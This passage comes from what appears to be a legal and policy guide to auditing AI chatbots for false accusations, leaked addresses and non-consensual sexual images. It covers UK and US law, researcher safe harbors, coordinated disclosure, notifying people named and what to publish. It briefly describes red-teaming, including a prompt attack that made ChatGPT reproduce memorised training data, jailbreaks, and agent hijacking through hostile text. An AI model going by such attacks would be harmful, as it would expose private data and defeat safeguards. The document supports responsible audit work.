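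Federal law on adults is looser. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish an intimate image of someone without consent, including a realistic fake, but not to make one. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* for March 2026 lists a House bill to ban production too, which had only been introduced at that point. After the outcry over Grok's images, the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, another bill on sexual deepfakes, and sent it to the House, according to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). MLex's *US senators add online safety provisions to the defense authorization* (2026) reports that by June, senators were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill. Some state laws go further than federal law.

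### Sexual images under British law

Since 6 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has made it an offence in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult who doesn't consent, unless the creator reasonably believes that the person does. Requesting such an image is a separate offence, even if nobody makes it. Neither offence requires sharing the image or intending harm. An auditor who used an image generator to undress a stranger could therefore be guilty, even if the auditor deleted the file unopened and the stranger never found out.

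The auditor could claim a "reasonable excuse" as a defence, but would have to prove it. The Act doesn't define the phrase, so an audit in the public interest might qualify. The argument would be much harder to win if the auditor could have used a volunteer. Ministers must review within two years how the defence is working.

It is also unclear how the offence of requesting applies to a prompt. The Act describes a request as something directed to a person or made available to people, and a lawyer could argue that a prompt to an image generator is neither. A prosecutor might reply that the prompt goes to the company that runs the generator, and a company is legally a person. The question matters most when the service refuses, because there is no image and only the request could be an offence.

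Auditors can avoid most of these problems by using volunteers who consent to both the request and the image. Reuters published its Grok test three days before the law took effect. A team repeating the test in London today would need signed consent forms dated before the first prompt, because its chat logs would show users telling Grok that the person in the photo had refused.

Auditors who build tools face another risk. Since 29 June 2026, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it an offence to make or supply a "thing" for use in generating fake intimate images, punishable by up to three years in prison. A "thing" includes a program and information in electronic form, so a shared script of working prompts might count. People have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use, or if they were preventing or investigating crime.

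Sexual images of children have been illegal for much longer. The British government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet confirms that creating, possessing or distributing AI-generated child abuse images is already a crime. The Act adds an offence of making or possessing models built to generate such images, though this offence was not yet in force in the latest published version of the law.

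### Britain's authorised testers

Britain, unlike the United States, has also created a power to authorise testing. Under sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a minister can make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to listed offences, including making indecent images of children and creating or requesting fake intimate images of adults. The regulations can set conditions and fees, and make it a crime to break the conditions.

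The Home Office minister told the opposition that the tests would cover extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images as well as child abuse material (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, gives AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as examples of bodies that might be authorised. A newspaper or a university laboratory might also get approval, but neither is an obvious candidate.

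The power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it has no effect until a minister makes regulations under it. None appear to have been made yet, so an auditor outside the existing exceptions probably doesn't have this defence. The defence wouldn't help with false accusations anyway, because defamation and data protection aren't on the list.

### The safe harbor proposal

The law will probably never list every harmless test, so researchers have also asked developers for a promise. In March 2024, Longpre and 22 co-authors proposed a two-part safe harbor.

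The legal half of the proposal is the company's promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. The proposal extends the Justice Department's definition of good-faith security research to any unwanted behaviour that a usage policy normally forbids users to elicit. That would include a false accusation.

The technical half of the permission is a promise not to suspend auditors' accounts. Abuse-detection systems act on what a user types, so a company may automatically lock out a professor it would never sue, and a legal promise alone wouldn't restore her account.

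Some companies already offered special access to researchers they selected. Longpre and colleagues considered this a poor substitute because a company can favour people who share its views, and applicants without inside contacts may never get a reply. Almost a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

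### The developers' case

Developers have good reason to hesitate, because anyone can claim to be a researcher. A man who wants fake nudes of a colleague can write "this is a safety test" at the top of his prompt. If that were enough to keep his account open, the safe harbor would protect the people the rules are meant to stop. The company sees only the prompt, which may be identical to a real researcher's.

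Longpre and colleagues propose two ways to keep account suspensions from blocking legitimate research. A developer could let trusted universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers beforehand, so that claiming to be a researcher wouldn't be enough to get protection. Or it could keep suspending suspicious accounts but give researchers a transparent way to appeal. Under either option, the developer's detection systems would keep running, and its promise of legal protection would still depend on a person's conduct rather than on whether they called themselves a researcher.

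The reply works well for text. If an abuser poses as a researcher to get a false accusation out of a chatbot, the company can still close his account when he spreads it, and he could have typed most of it himself. The reply works less well for sexual images, because a later investigation can't undo the creation of the picture. Developers are justified in requiring advance approval for those tests, along with proof that the people depicted consented.

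Universities can vouch for their staff quite easily, but a freelance reporter or a small campaign group may have nobody to vouch for them, and these are often the auditors a company would most like to avoid. An appeals process is better for them, provided that someone outside the company can review its decision.

### HackerOne's framework

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. According to HackerOne (2026), a company that adopts it promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised research. The promises cover only AI systems that the company owns or controls.

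HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* is unclear about whether it covers audits for false accusations. The AI version lists "unintended outputs" among the things it covers, and a criminal conviction invented by a chatbot is surely one. But the definition of good faith on the same page was written for security research, and refers to testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability". The page also says that AI research deserves protection even if it isn't traditional security work, so the broader reading is probably intended.

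However, adopting the framework doesn't change what a company's programme covers. A developer could display the badge and still limit its programme to problems such as break-ins and stolen data. An auditor should ask in writing whether false statements about people are in scope.

The definition also requires the work to be "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". An audit that uses volunteers and keeps its results private easily meets this condition, but one that enters 600 strangers' names and stores accusations against them might not. An auditor who is careless about the people named could therefore lose the protection.

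HackerOne says a company shouldn't decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and shouldn't withdraw protection afterwards. If the two sides disagree, it says they should look to best practice in security research. That is a fair rule for security flaws, where practice is well established, but there is much less agreed practice for testing what chatbots produce about people.

HackerOne's announcement names no company that has adopted the framework, though it lists Anthropic as a customer. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of their own research programmes. OpenAI commissions testers it has vetted. Anthropic's disclosure policy limits security researchers to what is "minimally required" to show that a vulnerability may exist. That limit makes sense for a break-in, where one success is enough evidence. But an auditor measuring how often a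 chatbot defames people needs hundreds of replies, and a rule of this kind could forbid all but the first.

### What a developer cannot promise

If a developer gives an auditor everything on this list, and the auditor then sends a colleague a spreadsheet saying that a school caretaker is a thief, the caretaker can still sue. He never agreed to the safe harbor, and a contract between the developer and the auditor can't take away his rights.

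The developer's permission matters in hacking cases because the offence consists of using a computer without permission. It is no defence to defamation, which depends on what the auditor told other people, and it doesn't replace the auditor's own duties under European data protection law. Under the English law on fake intimate images, only the person shown in the picture can consent, and the developer can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges.

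Security programmes already recognise this limit when a flaw affects another business. GitHub, a code-hosting company, says it may pass details of a researcher's report to an affected third party, but only after telling the researcher and getting the third party's commitment not to take legal action. The same approach would be unfair to the caretaker. He would have to give up his claims before learning what the chatbot had said about him, and unlike a business, he probably has no lawyer to advise him.

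HackerOne doesn't explain in its announcement what supporting a researcher against third parties would involve. A letter confirming that the test was authorised would do little in a defamation case. A promise to pay the auditor's legal costs and any damages would help more. Longpre and colleagues used the word "indemnifying" in their proposal. Such a promise would also be better for the caretaker, who could still bring his claim and would be more likely to get paid if he won.

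## Whom to tell before publishing

When an auditor sees a chatbot falsely accuse a school caretaker of theft, the developer and the caretaker usually don't know about it. The developer could try to stop the accusation from appearing again, and the caretaker could ask for a correction, but only if someone tells them. Security researchers have a well-established procedure for telling the developer, but there is no equivalent for telling the caretaker, so auditors have to borrow from other fields, mainly medicine.

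### How security researchers report a flaw

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw in software reports it privately to the company that can fix it. The company acknowledges the report, checks it and works on a repair, and the two sides agree on when to publish. Researchers usually set a deadline, often 90 days, and publish when it expires even if the company hasn't finished. Without a deadline, a company could keep a flaw secret indefinitely by never repairing it.

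Waiting to publish a flaw until it is repaired protects users, because earlier publication would help attackers. In the May 2026 rules for its bug bounty (a programme that pays people for reporting flaws), Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and asks researchers to tell nobody else until it has given written confirmation. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers the reverse case, where OpenAI finds flaws in other people's software.

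Researchers have used the procedure for chatbots too. On 11 July 2023, a team from Google DeepMind and several universities found a way to make ChatGPT drop its usual style and reproduce text memorised from its training data. They report recovering more than 10,000 examples for about $200 (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*). They told OpenAI on 30 August and gave it 90 days before publishing.

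The procedure suited this flaw quite well. Anyone could have copied the method, as far as the researchers knew it worked on only one company's model, and OpenAI could at least try to block the prompts that triggered it. But other people discovered the same trick in early August, before the team had told OpenAI, although they didn't realise the text was training data. The 90 days began 50 days after the team's discovery, so the public waited at least 140 days.

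### Where the procedure fits badly

Unlike a software flaw, which usually stays the same until it is repaired, a chatbot's false accusation may appear in only some replies to the same prompt. If the chatbot accuses a caretaker in one reply out of 20, an engineer who tries the prompt once has a 95 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong and may close the report. The auditor should therefore report how many attempts it took to produce the accusation, with enough detail to repeat the test.

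In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that to fix a flaw effectively, they need to know the model, its version, the user's location, and whether the user reached the model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most of the reporting forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

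The same falsehood may also appear in several companies' products, because the models learned from similar text or because they retrieve the same false page. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so the auditor has to tell each developer separately. Their own system, also called FLARE-AI, makes this easier by sending one report to all the developers, security agencies and incident databases the reporter selects. That works well for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards), but a report about the caretaker would spread his name and the accusation to people who can't fix the problem. The auditor should send the full text only to the developers whose models produced it, and leave the caretaker's name out of every other copy.

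Developers also have fewer ways to repair a false accusation than an ordinary software bug, because a model has no line of code that contains the accusation. They can filter out the specific claim, make the chatbot search the web before it answers, or stop it from discussing anyone with that name. Further training might make false accusations rarer, but nobody can guarantee that it will remove a particular one.

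Secrecy also matters less when the flaw is that a chatbot makes false accusations. Reporting it barely helps a malicious person, since anyone who wants to spread a lie about the caretaker can write it without a chatbot. But a stalker could learn from a report which chatbot gives out home addresses, and someone who wants fake nudes could learn which image generator makes them. The usual reasons for delay apply to these two cases, at least until the weakness is widely known.

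### Where developers want reports sent

The main bug bounties mostly exclude false statements about people. Anthropic's programme excludes hallucinations, jailbreaks and harmful content, though the company gives a separate email address for safety problems with its models. OpenAI's policy on security vulnerabilities excludes hallucinations and directs people to "dedicated channels". Google (2023) excluded hallucinations and factually inaccurate answers when it first extended its bounty to generative AI. It launched a dedicated AI programme in October 2025, and SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that this programme excludes jailbreaks and alignment issues, although Google encourages people to report them. Google's *How we're securing the AI frontier* confirms that content concerns belong in a different reporting channel.

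OpenAI comes closest to accepting such reports. Under the safety bounty it launched in March (OpenAI, 2026), it may consider other flaws case by case if they create a direct path to user harm and have a discrete fix. A false accusation might meet neither condition. The caretaker isn't the user in the conversation that harms him, and the only discrete fix may be to block his name. The programme also requires attacks in which hostile text hijacks someone's AI agent to work at least half the time. If OpenAI applied a similar standard to false accusations, it would reject one that appears in 5% of replies.

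Developers have a reasonable argument for these exclusions. In the rules for its first bounty, launched in 2023, OpenAI explained that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as TechTarget reported. A company that paid for every hallucination would also attract an endless supply of them. But instead of money, auditors mostly need someone to read the report, acknowledge it and say what the company will do. A content channel may offer none of this. In its bounty rules, for example, Anthropic promises a reply within three business days, but that promise may not cover an email about the caretaker.

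Many AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to didn't know which reporting channels existed. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, which could deter a graduate student who broke the terms of use during the test from reporting. Nine allow public disclosure. For now, an auditor should probably use the content channel, send a copy to the developer's legal department, and keep proof of both.

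### Notice and fault in libel law

The copy to the legal department matters because American defamation law requires proof of fault. A private individual has to show that the company was negligent, and a public figure has to prove actual malice. Nobody at the company knows when designing a model that it will accuse a particular caretaker of theft, so a warning could make either much easier to show.

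Eugene Volokh, the law professor whose question to ChatGPT produced the false accusation against Jonathan Turley, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* that once someone shows an AI company that its chatbot's statement is false, for instance because the article it quotes doesn't exist, somebody at the company knows. The company could then add the claim to a table of known falsehoods and check replies against the table before users see them. If it does nothing and the chatbot repeats the claim, Volokh argues, the company is acting with knowledge that the claim is false or reckless disregard for whether it is, which amounts to actual malice.

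He compares the company to a reporter who calls the subject of a story before publishing it, is told the story is wrong, and then has to look into it. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton*, the Supreme Court upheld a finding of actual malice against a newspaper where nobody had listened to tapes the plaintiff had made available. On this reasoning, a developer couldn't protect itself by leaving complaints unread.

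Volokh accepts that a filter would sometimes block harmless statements and sometimes miss a reworded accusation, and he asks the company only to take reasonable steps. He also wouldn't expect it to investigate a real dispute, in which the chatbot accurately reports what a credible source has alleged and the person denies it. Without this exception, anyone could demand the removal of true but embarrassing statements about their past. Even with it, a company will probably delete too much, because it risks a lawsuit when it ignores a complaint and risks nothing when it deletes a true statement.

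Despite this problem, a claim based on notice has a practical advantage over one based on a model's design. Volokh (2023) acknowledges in *Large Libel Models* that design claims may force lay judges and juries to decide which designs are feasible. A notice claim depends more on what the company knew and what it did next, questions that courts already decide in ordinary libel cases.

### Starbuck v. Google

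A court has now accepted a version of this argument, though only provisionally. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge, Adams (2026), refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's suit, relying partly on warnings that Google had received. Starbuck complained publicly about false statements by Bard in December 2023, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. He complained again in February 2024. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The 22 outputs he is suing over came after both letters, between 14 August and 17 October 2025.

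Adams reasoned that the letters might have identified the same false statements and reached the people responsible for Google's AI, who might have been able to act but didn't. If so, this would be evidence of actual malice. The ruling distinguishes the case from *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the output was probably false.

This is still only a possibility. At this stage a Delaware court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether he could conceivably win. Neither side had given the court the letters, so the judge didn't know which falsehoods they mentioned, if any. To win, Starbuck will need clear and convincing evidence that particular people at Google acted with actual malice. The ruling lets the case continue to discovery, when the two sides have to exchange evidence, but it doesn't find Google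 liable.

PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* quotes Google as saying that the claims mostly concern Bard's hallucinations, which the company addressed in 2023. The judge wouldn't disregard the early complaints for that reason, because Google had combined Bard with Gemini in February 2024 and the two might share a defect. Developers often respond to an audit by pointing out that the model is out of date. If other courts follow the judge's reasoning, a warning about an old model could still count against the developer when that model's successor makes similar mistakes.

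Starbuck also argues that Google acted with actual malice because its own AI described a deliberate bias against him. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this "sensational" theory. The judge allowed this argument too, because nobody has yet examined how the AI came to give that reply. The letters are much better evidence of actual malice than a chatbot's account of itself.

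A similar case is under way in Illinois. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), James Keene, whose life inspired a television series, alleges that Google falsely described him as serving a life sentence in May 2025 and again in June 2026. He also alleges that false claims continued until at least late September 2026, long after he had complained to the company. A federal judge let part of the case proceed that month. Keene hasn't proved these allegations, but if he does, they would show how long false claims can continue after the person they describe has complained.

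An auditor's email could work much like Starbuck's letters, because Volokh's argument depends on what the company knows, not who told it. The email should quote the false statement, explain how the auditor knows it is false, give the date and model version, and ask for an acknowledgement. The auditor should keep a copy, since the missing letters are an obvious weakness in Starbuck's case so far. But only the caretaker could sue, and he can't rely on an email he doesn't know about. He may also have little time to find out, since people in England normally have only a year to sue for libel.

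### The case against a long wait

While an auditor waits to publish, other users may receive the same kind of false accusation. Suppose users ask a chatbot 50,000 neutral questions a day about private individuals, and one reply in 1,000 contains a false accusation. Over a 90-day wait, users would receive another 4,500 such replies. Some readers would be employers or landlords, who might have checked the claim if they had known about the fault.

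The developer may also spend the 90 days fixing only the responses to the prompts in the report. This is a sensible first step for the people named in those prompts, but it could make the product look fixed when it isn't.

Journalists normally move faster, sending the company their findings, giving it a few days to comment, and then publishing. After asking for comment, Reuters ran a second round of prompts on Grok and found that the problem persisted. Auditors could combine the two approaches by reporting each serious output as soon as they have checked it, setting a publication date a week or two later, and retesting just before then.

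An auditor can detect a narrow repair by withholding some of the prompts from the developer. For example, an auditor might randomly divide 80 prompts into two halves, with 12 of the 40 in each half producing a false accusation, and give the developer only one half. If the retest produces no accusations from the reported prompts but 11 from the others, the developer has blocked the reported prompts without fixing the fault. If both numbers fall to zero, the repair is probably broader. The auditor should withhold only different wordings and still identify everyone affected, because if a chatbot is giving out someone's home address, the developer needs to know whose it is.

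Rare accusations need a longer retest. If a chatbot accuses someone in one reply out of 20 and the developer changes nothing, there is still a 36 per cent chance that 20 new replies will all be harmless, assuming replies are independent. With 59 replies, that chance falls to 5 per cent. Most of these retests should use the names of volunteers or, with their consent, of people the chatbot has already accused.

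A longer wait, up to the usual 90 days, makes sense if publication would reveal a dangerous weakness that abusers don't know about and that the developer is actually working to fix. This could easily be true of a chatbot that leaks addresses, but it wasn't true of Grok's sexualised images, which had caused a public outcry before Reuters ran its test.

### What happened after Volokh told Turley

After ChatGPT falsely named Turley in an answer about misconduct by law professors, Volokh emailed him. Turley later wrote that he found the accusation comical at first and then more menacing. He decided to tell the story himself in USA Today, where he could explain why the accusation was impossible. Because Volokh had told him privately, Turley could choose whether to make it public and who would explain it.

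Going public didn't solve the problem. Microsoft's Bing soon repeated the falsehood, and in late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message when it was about to write Turley's name. The same thing happened with several other names, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over a false claim that he had a criminal conviction, and Guido Scorza, a member of Italy's data protection authority. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name David Mayer by mistake, but it didn't explain the others. It may have blocked the names of people who had complained or whose cases had attracted attention, though Turley said he hadn't sued.

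Blocking a name stops the false accusation, but it also stops every other answer that includes the name. ChatGPT could no longer tell a student where Turley taught or summarise an article that mentioned him. The block also affects everyone who shares the name, which is a serious problem with a name as common as David Mayer. For an estate agent who depends on new clients finding her, a block might do more harm than the accusation would have.

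An auditor who tells only the developer could prompt a fix that the person named would have refused, such as blocking their name. It is better to contact the person first if that takes only a day or two. Otherwise, the auditor can ask the developer to correct the false claim and not to block the name without the person's agreement. The auditor should also save the original reply, because after the fix the person may have no other way to see what the chatbot produced.

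### Whether to tell the person named

The strongest reason to tell the caretaker is that he can do things the auditor can't. He can request a correction, use his rights under European data protection law, warn his employer or consult a lawyer. He may also be able to explain the accusation, for instance if it fits a local man with the same name. Mark Walters found out about ChatGPT's accusation against him after Riehl, the journalist who had received it, contacted him. He could not have sued OpenAI without knowing about it.

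But the message can also do harm. The caretaker may worry about an accusation that nobody else will ever see. A colleague may open the letter, or the caretaker may mistake it for blackmail, much as the recipients of Princeton's emails mistook them for legal threats. If he complains publicly, the accusation will become easier to find. The auditor also has to look up his contact details, which means collecting more information about a man who never agreed to the test.

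The developer's rules could also restrict whom the auditor tells. Anthropic asks people who report to its bounty programme not to disclose a flaw to any third party until it has confirmed in writing. Taken literally, this would include the caretaker. The rule probably doesn't apply to false accusations, because hallucinations are outside the programme. Still, a company has no good claim to decide whether people may learn what its product outputs about them, so the auditor should make clear in the first email that it will contact the people named without waiting for permission.

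### What medicine does with unexpected findings

Medical researchers face a similar decision when, for example, a volunteer's brain scan for a memory study shows what looks like a tumour. This is called an incidental finding, a result outside the study's purpose that could matter to the participant. In 2013 a US presidential commission on bioethics recommended that researchers plan for such findings and tell participants beforehand how they will handle them.

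Researchers generally tell a participant about a finding if a proper check confirms it, the condition is serious, and the participant can act on it. They also try to respect a participant's wish not to know. They don't report every faint shadow on a scan, because many are harmless and follow-up tests can cause worry and injury.

Auditors can use most of this. They can decide before the test what they will report, repeat the prompt before alarming anyone, and concentrate on serious accusations that the person can do something about. But unlike a tumour, which is there whether or not anyone scans for it, an accusation may exist only because the auditor asked, so it is more important to find out whether ordinary users would see it.

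The wish not to know is also harder to respect. An auditor can ask volunteers about it on the consent form, but asking the caretaker whether he wants to know what a chatbot produced about him tells him that something is wrong. A short first letter is probably the best compromise. In it, the researchers could explain that their study found a chatbot giving inaccurate information about him, that they found no support for it and haven't published it, and that he can have the details if he wants them. Leaving out the accusation also protects him if somebody else opens the letter.

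### The person in the Carlini paper

One early study of language models handled this question carefully. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce 604 passages from its training data. Of these, 46 named individuals outside the news. One gave a person's full name, address, email address, phone number and fax number, all accurate.

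The researchers wanted to use this passage as their opening example. They masked the personal details, told the person before publication what they planned to show, and got permission. They also masked the personal information they found about other people and told OpenAI about their results.

Carlini and colleagues don't report contacting anyone else named in the passages. This seems reasonable, because all the information was already on the public web and they had hidden the details. They still recognised that using public information in a new setting can violate someone's privacy. The person in their example had shared the contact details for a software project, but the model could output them for anyone who prompted it in the right way.

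Their approach is a sensible minimum. Anyone whom readers might identify from a publication should hear about it first and be able to refuse. But this doesn't cover a caretaker who won't appear in the publication at all. Hiding his name from the auditor's readers solves only part of his problem, because the AI may keep giving users the false accusation against him.

### A threshold for telling someone

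Auditors could decide by looking at severity, repeatability and identifiability:

| Test | Reasons to tell the person | Reasons not to |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | A reader might dismiss, attack or shun the person | The error is trivial, such as a wrong hobby |
| Repeatability | The output returns in new sessions with a neutral prompt | It appeared once, or only after the auditor supplied the accusation |
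| Identifiability | The reply gives the right town, job or employer | The reply contains only a common name |

If an output meets all three tests, the auditor should normally tell the person it describes. A reasonable standard for repeatability might be that the output appears in at least two of 20 replies. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but auditors should choose it before collecting replies, when they don't yet know how many people they would have to notify.

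There should be two exceptions. If a chatbot reveals the current address of someone hiding from a violent partner, a single output is enough reason to tell that person. The auditor should also tell anyone the published report might identify, whatever the other results.

Suppose a neutral question about the caretaker produces the false accusation of theft in 14 of 20 new sessions, and the replies name his town and school correctly. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 46 to 88 per cent, so anyone who asks the model about him is quite likely to see the accusation, and he could lose his job over it. The auditor should write to him within days, without waiting for the developer's reply.

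Suppose that in the same audit, the chatbot once accuses an estate agent with a very common name of a violent crime. The reply doesn't mention her town or employer, and the other 19 replies contain no accusation. This accusation is more serious than theft, but one reply in 20 is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.1 to 25 per cent. The auditor therefore runs the prompt another 40 times and gets no more accusations, which lowers the upper limit to about 9 per cent.

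That still isn't negligible, but nobody who reads the accusation could tell which of many people it is about. A letter to the estate agent might be what first connects her with it. The auditor should report the fault to the developer and not contact her, unless European law requires a notice or later replies include details that fit her.

The threshold also resolves much of the objection that auditors can't contact thousands of people, because an audit just large enough to find a rare fault should produce only about three false accusations. Leaked addresses are a harder problem because, at the rate Futurism found with Grok, an audit of 3,000 people would expose the current addresses of about 900. An auditor who can't write to that many people should stop the audit long before it exposes that many addresses.

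## What to publish and what to withhold

After telling the developer and the people named, an auditor still has to decide how much of an accusation to publish. In March 2023, Eugene Volokh asked ChatGPT about a man, and it produced a false claim that the man had pleaded guilty to a federal crime. Volokh published the exchange on his blog but replaced the man's name with "R.R.", because he didn't want Google searches for the name to bring up the falsehood.

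### What the initials protected

Volokh printed his questions and ChatGPT's replies in order, so readers could see how the story developed. When he asked ChatGPT for its source, it changed the year of the guilty plea and added a second offence. It then produced quotations attributed to The Guardian, Reuters and The Washington Post, none of which he could find. He offered the unedited transcript to researchers and asked readers to tell him quickly about any mistakes.

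The post needed correcting. Volokh had attributed the replies to GPT-4 when they came from the older GPT-3.5. He had also added an update saying that R.R.'s name alone produced similar results in a separate session. He withdrew it after a colleague entered the name herself, got no mention of a guilty plea, and suggested that his earlier queries might have influenced his results. She could run this check only because she knew who R.R. was.

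The initials do what Volokh wanted, since an employer who searches for the man's name is unlikely to find the post. They protect him much less from someone who reads the post and wants to identify him, because it still gives his line of business, the real accusation against him, who made it and which newspaper's website carried it. Someone in the same industry might recognise him at once, and a stranger could probably find his name with a search or two. The stranger would also find the real accusation, which makes the invented guilty plea easier to believe.

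Volokh had a reason to include some of this. His first question assumed that somebody had accused R.R. of something, and he needed to show that such an accusation existed. But he could have written only that R.R. had faced a public accusation about his business, and shared the other details only with researchers who asked.

He had a similar problem when he asked GPT-4 for a list of crimes by law professors. At least four of the six items appeared to be invented. He printed one as an example and removed the professor's name and university, but left in a quotation attributed to a named federal prosecutor. Each chief federal prosecutor covers one district, so that name could narrow the search considerably. Before publishing, an auditor could ask someone outside the project to spend 20 minutes trying to identify the person from the draft.

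### Liability for repeating an accusation

English law holds people who repeat a libel responsible for it, so an auditor can't avoid liability by writing "according to ChatGPT" in front of an accusation. American law has a similar rule, although the claimant also has to prove fault.

Saying clearly that the accusation is false helps a lot more, because courts read a publication as a whole. In 1995 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled on a newspaper article about a pornographic computer game whose makers had put the faces of two soap opera actors on other people's nearly naked bodies. The newspaper had printed some of the pictures under a large headline. The actors lost their libel case because the text explained that the makers had used their faces without permission. The explanation did much less for the actors than for the newspaper, because readers had still seen the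 actors' faces in pornographic poses.

A label can also fail to protect the auditor:

- **It gets separated from the accusation.** A headline, a screenshot or a row copied from a spreadsheet may reach people who never see the explanation.
- **It is too weak.** If an auditor writes only that they found no support for a claim, some readers will suspect that it is true. English law can treat a statement that there are grounds to suspect someone as defamatory.
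- **The claim concerns private life.** In England, a person can sue for misuse of private information whether the information is true or false. Calling an invented illness or affair false therefore doesn't necessarily end the case, and data protection law may apply as well.

An auditor can do better than a general warning by stating that an article the AI cited doesn't exist and explaining how they checked. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Washington Post on ChatGPT Making Up Defamatory Accusations* quotes OpenAI and Microsoft as saying that they warn users about possible errors or tell them they are dealing with an AI system. Volokh doubts that such disclaimers would be much of a defence, although the court in *Walters v. OpenAI* later gave some weight to ChatGPT's warnings.

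### Protection for research and the public interest

Section 4 of England's Defamation Act 2013 gives auditors a useful defence. It protects a statement on a matter of public interest if the publisher reasonably believed that publishing it was in the public interest. To decide whether the belief was reasonable, courts ask whether the publisher made the checks one could expect of someone in their position. An auditor who searched for the article the AI cited and asked the person named about the claim would have a good case that they did.

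Publishing the person's name is harder to justify. A popular chatbot's tendency to invent crimes is clearly of public interest, but a judge may ask why readers needed to know the name of the school caretaker it falsely accused.

Section 6 protects a statement on a scientific or academic matter in a scientific or academic journal if the editor and at least one independent expert reviewed its merit before publication. The defence fails if the statement was made with malice. Section 6 also protects fair and accurate summaries of a protected article. But many audits first appear as blog posts, campaign group reports or preprints (papers posted before peer review), which section 6 doesn't cover. Reviewers may also check the statistics carefully without considering whether the paper should name anyone.

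The United States has no general equivalent of section 6. American auditors rely mainly on the requirement that plaintiffs prove fault and on the rule that a true statement isn't defamatory. "This chatbot falsely accused a caretaker of theft" is true if the auditor's evidence is sound. But if a court reads the publication as accusing the caretaker, the fault requirement will offer the auditor little protection, because knowing that the accusation was false meets the standard for actual malice.

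Some American courts also protect "neutral reportage", meaning accurate and impartial reports of newsworthy accusations, even if the reporter doesn't believe them. The doctrine comes from a 1977 case about a responsible organisation's accusations against public figures. Other courts have rejected it, and it would fit a chatbot's accusation against a caretaker poorly anyway. Both countries protect fair and accurate reports of court proceedings much more firmly, so writers take less risk when they describe what Mark Walters or Robby Starbuck alleged in court.

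### How a denial spread the accusation

Jonathan Turley learned from Volokh's email that ChatGPT had falsely accused him. In *Defamed by ChatGPT*, Turley (2023) explains that he had long ago stopped responding to false claims about himself because repeating them is enough to taint an academic. This time he responded in a USA Today column, which reproduced the accusation and its invented newspaper quotation.

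Later that week, The Washington Post tried Volokh's prompt again. ChatGPT no longer named Turley, but Microsoft's Bing chatbot did. Will Oremus, one of the two reporters on the story, wrote on social media that Bing repeated the accusation and cited Turley's own column and several pages summarising it.

Bing ran on GPT-4 and might have invented the accusation on its own. But its citations suggest that it found Turley's column and misread it, in which case his denial gave the accusation its first real source. Other people's summaries of the column made this worse, because Turley could correct only the column itself.

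Readers also posted new falsehoods on his blog. One asked ChatGPT a loaded question about him and posted the reply in the comments, including a different false accusation. Another posted an invented story about two members of Congress. Both apparently wanted to show that ChatGPT was unreliable, but their examples are now on a public page where search engines can find them.

Newer systems often handle denials better. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse, and a summary of this kind led to Ashley MacIsaac losing a concert.

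The result may not apply to private individuals. Journalists and officials often debunk foreign propaganda, so a chatbot can find several pages refuting it. If an auditor publishes an accusation against a caretaker, the auditor's page may be the only one on the subject, and a chatbot that misreads it would have no other source to correct the error.

### Whether corrections help

Full Fact put its questions to the chatbots before and after publishing its fact checks, which gives some idea of how well corrections work. The first round produced 39 major errors. After publication, Full Fact listed seven, of which six repeated a model's earlier mistake and one was new. Some of the improved answers cited Full Fact's articles.

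| Model | Errors after the fact checks |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro | Both still described a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Still gave the wrong date for footage of a march, and still called real footage of a market fire AI-generated |
| Grok | Still described a fake protest video and a fake picture of a human chain as real, and newly denied that the mayor of New York was the mayor |

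This is encouraging, but Full Fact's articles may not account for all of the improvement. Other outlets may have debunked the same claims in the meantime, and a chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next. An auditor could measure the effect better by randomly choosing which of several harmless falsehoods to correct first, and comparing answers about the corrected and uncorrected ones before correcting the rest.

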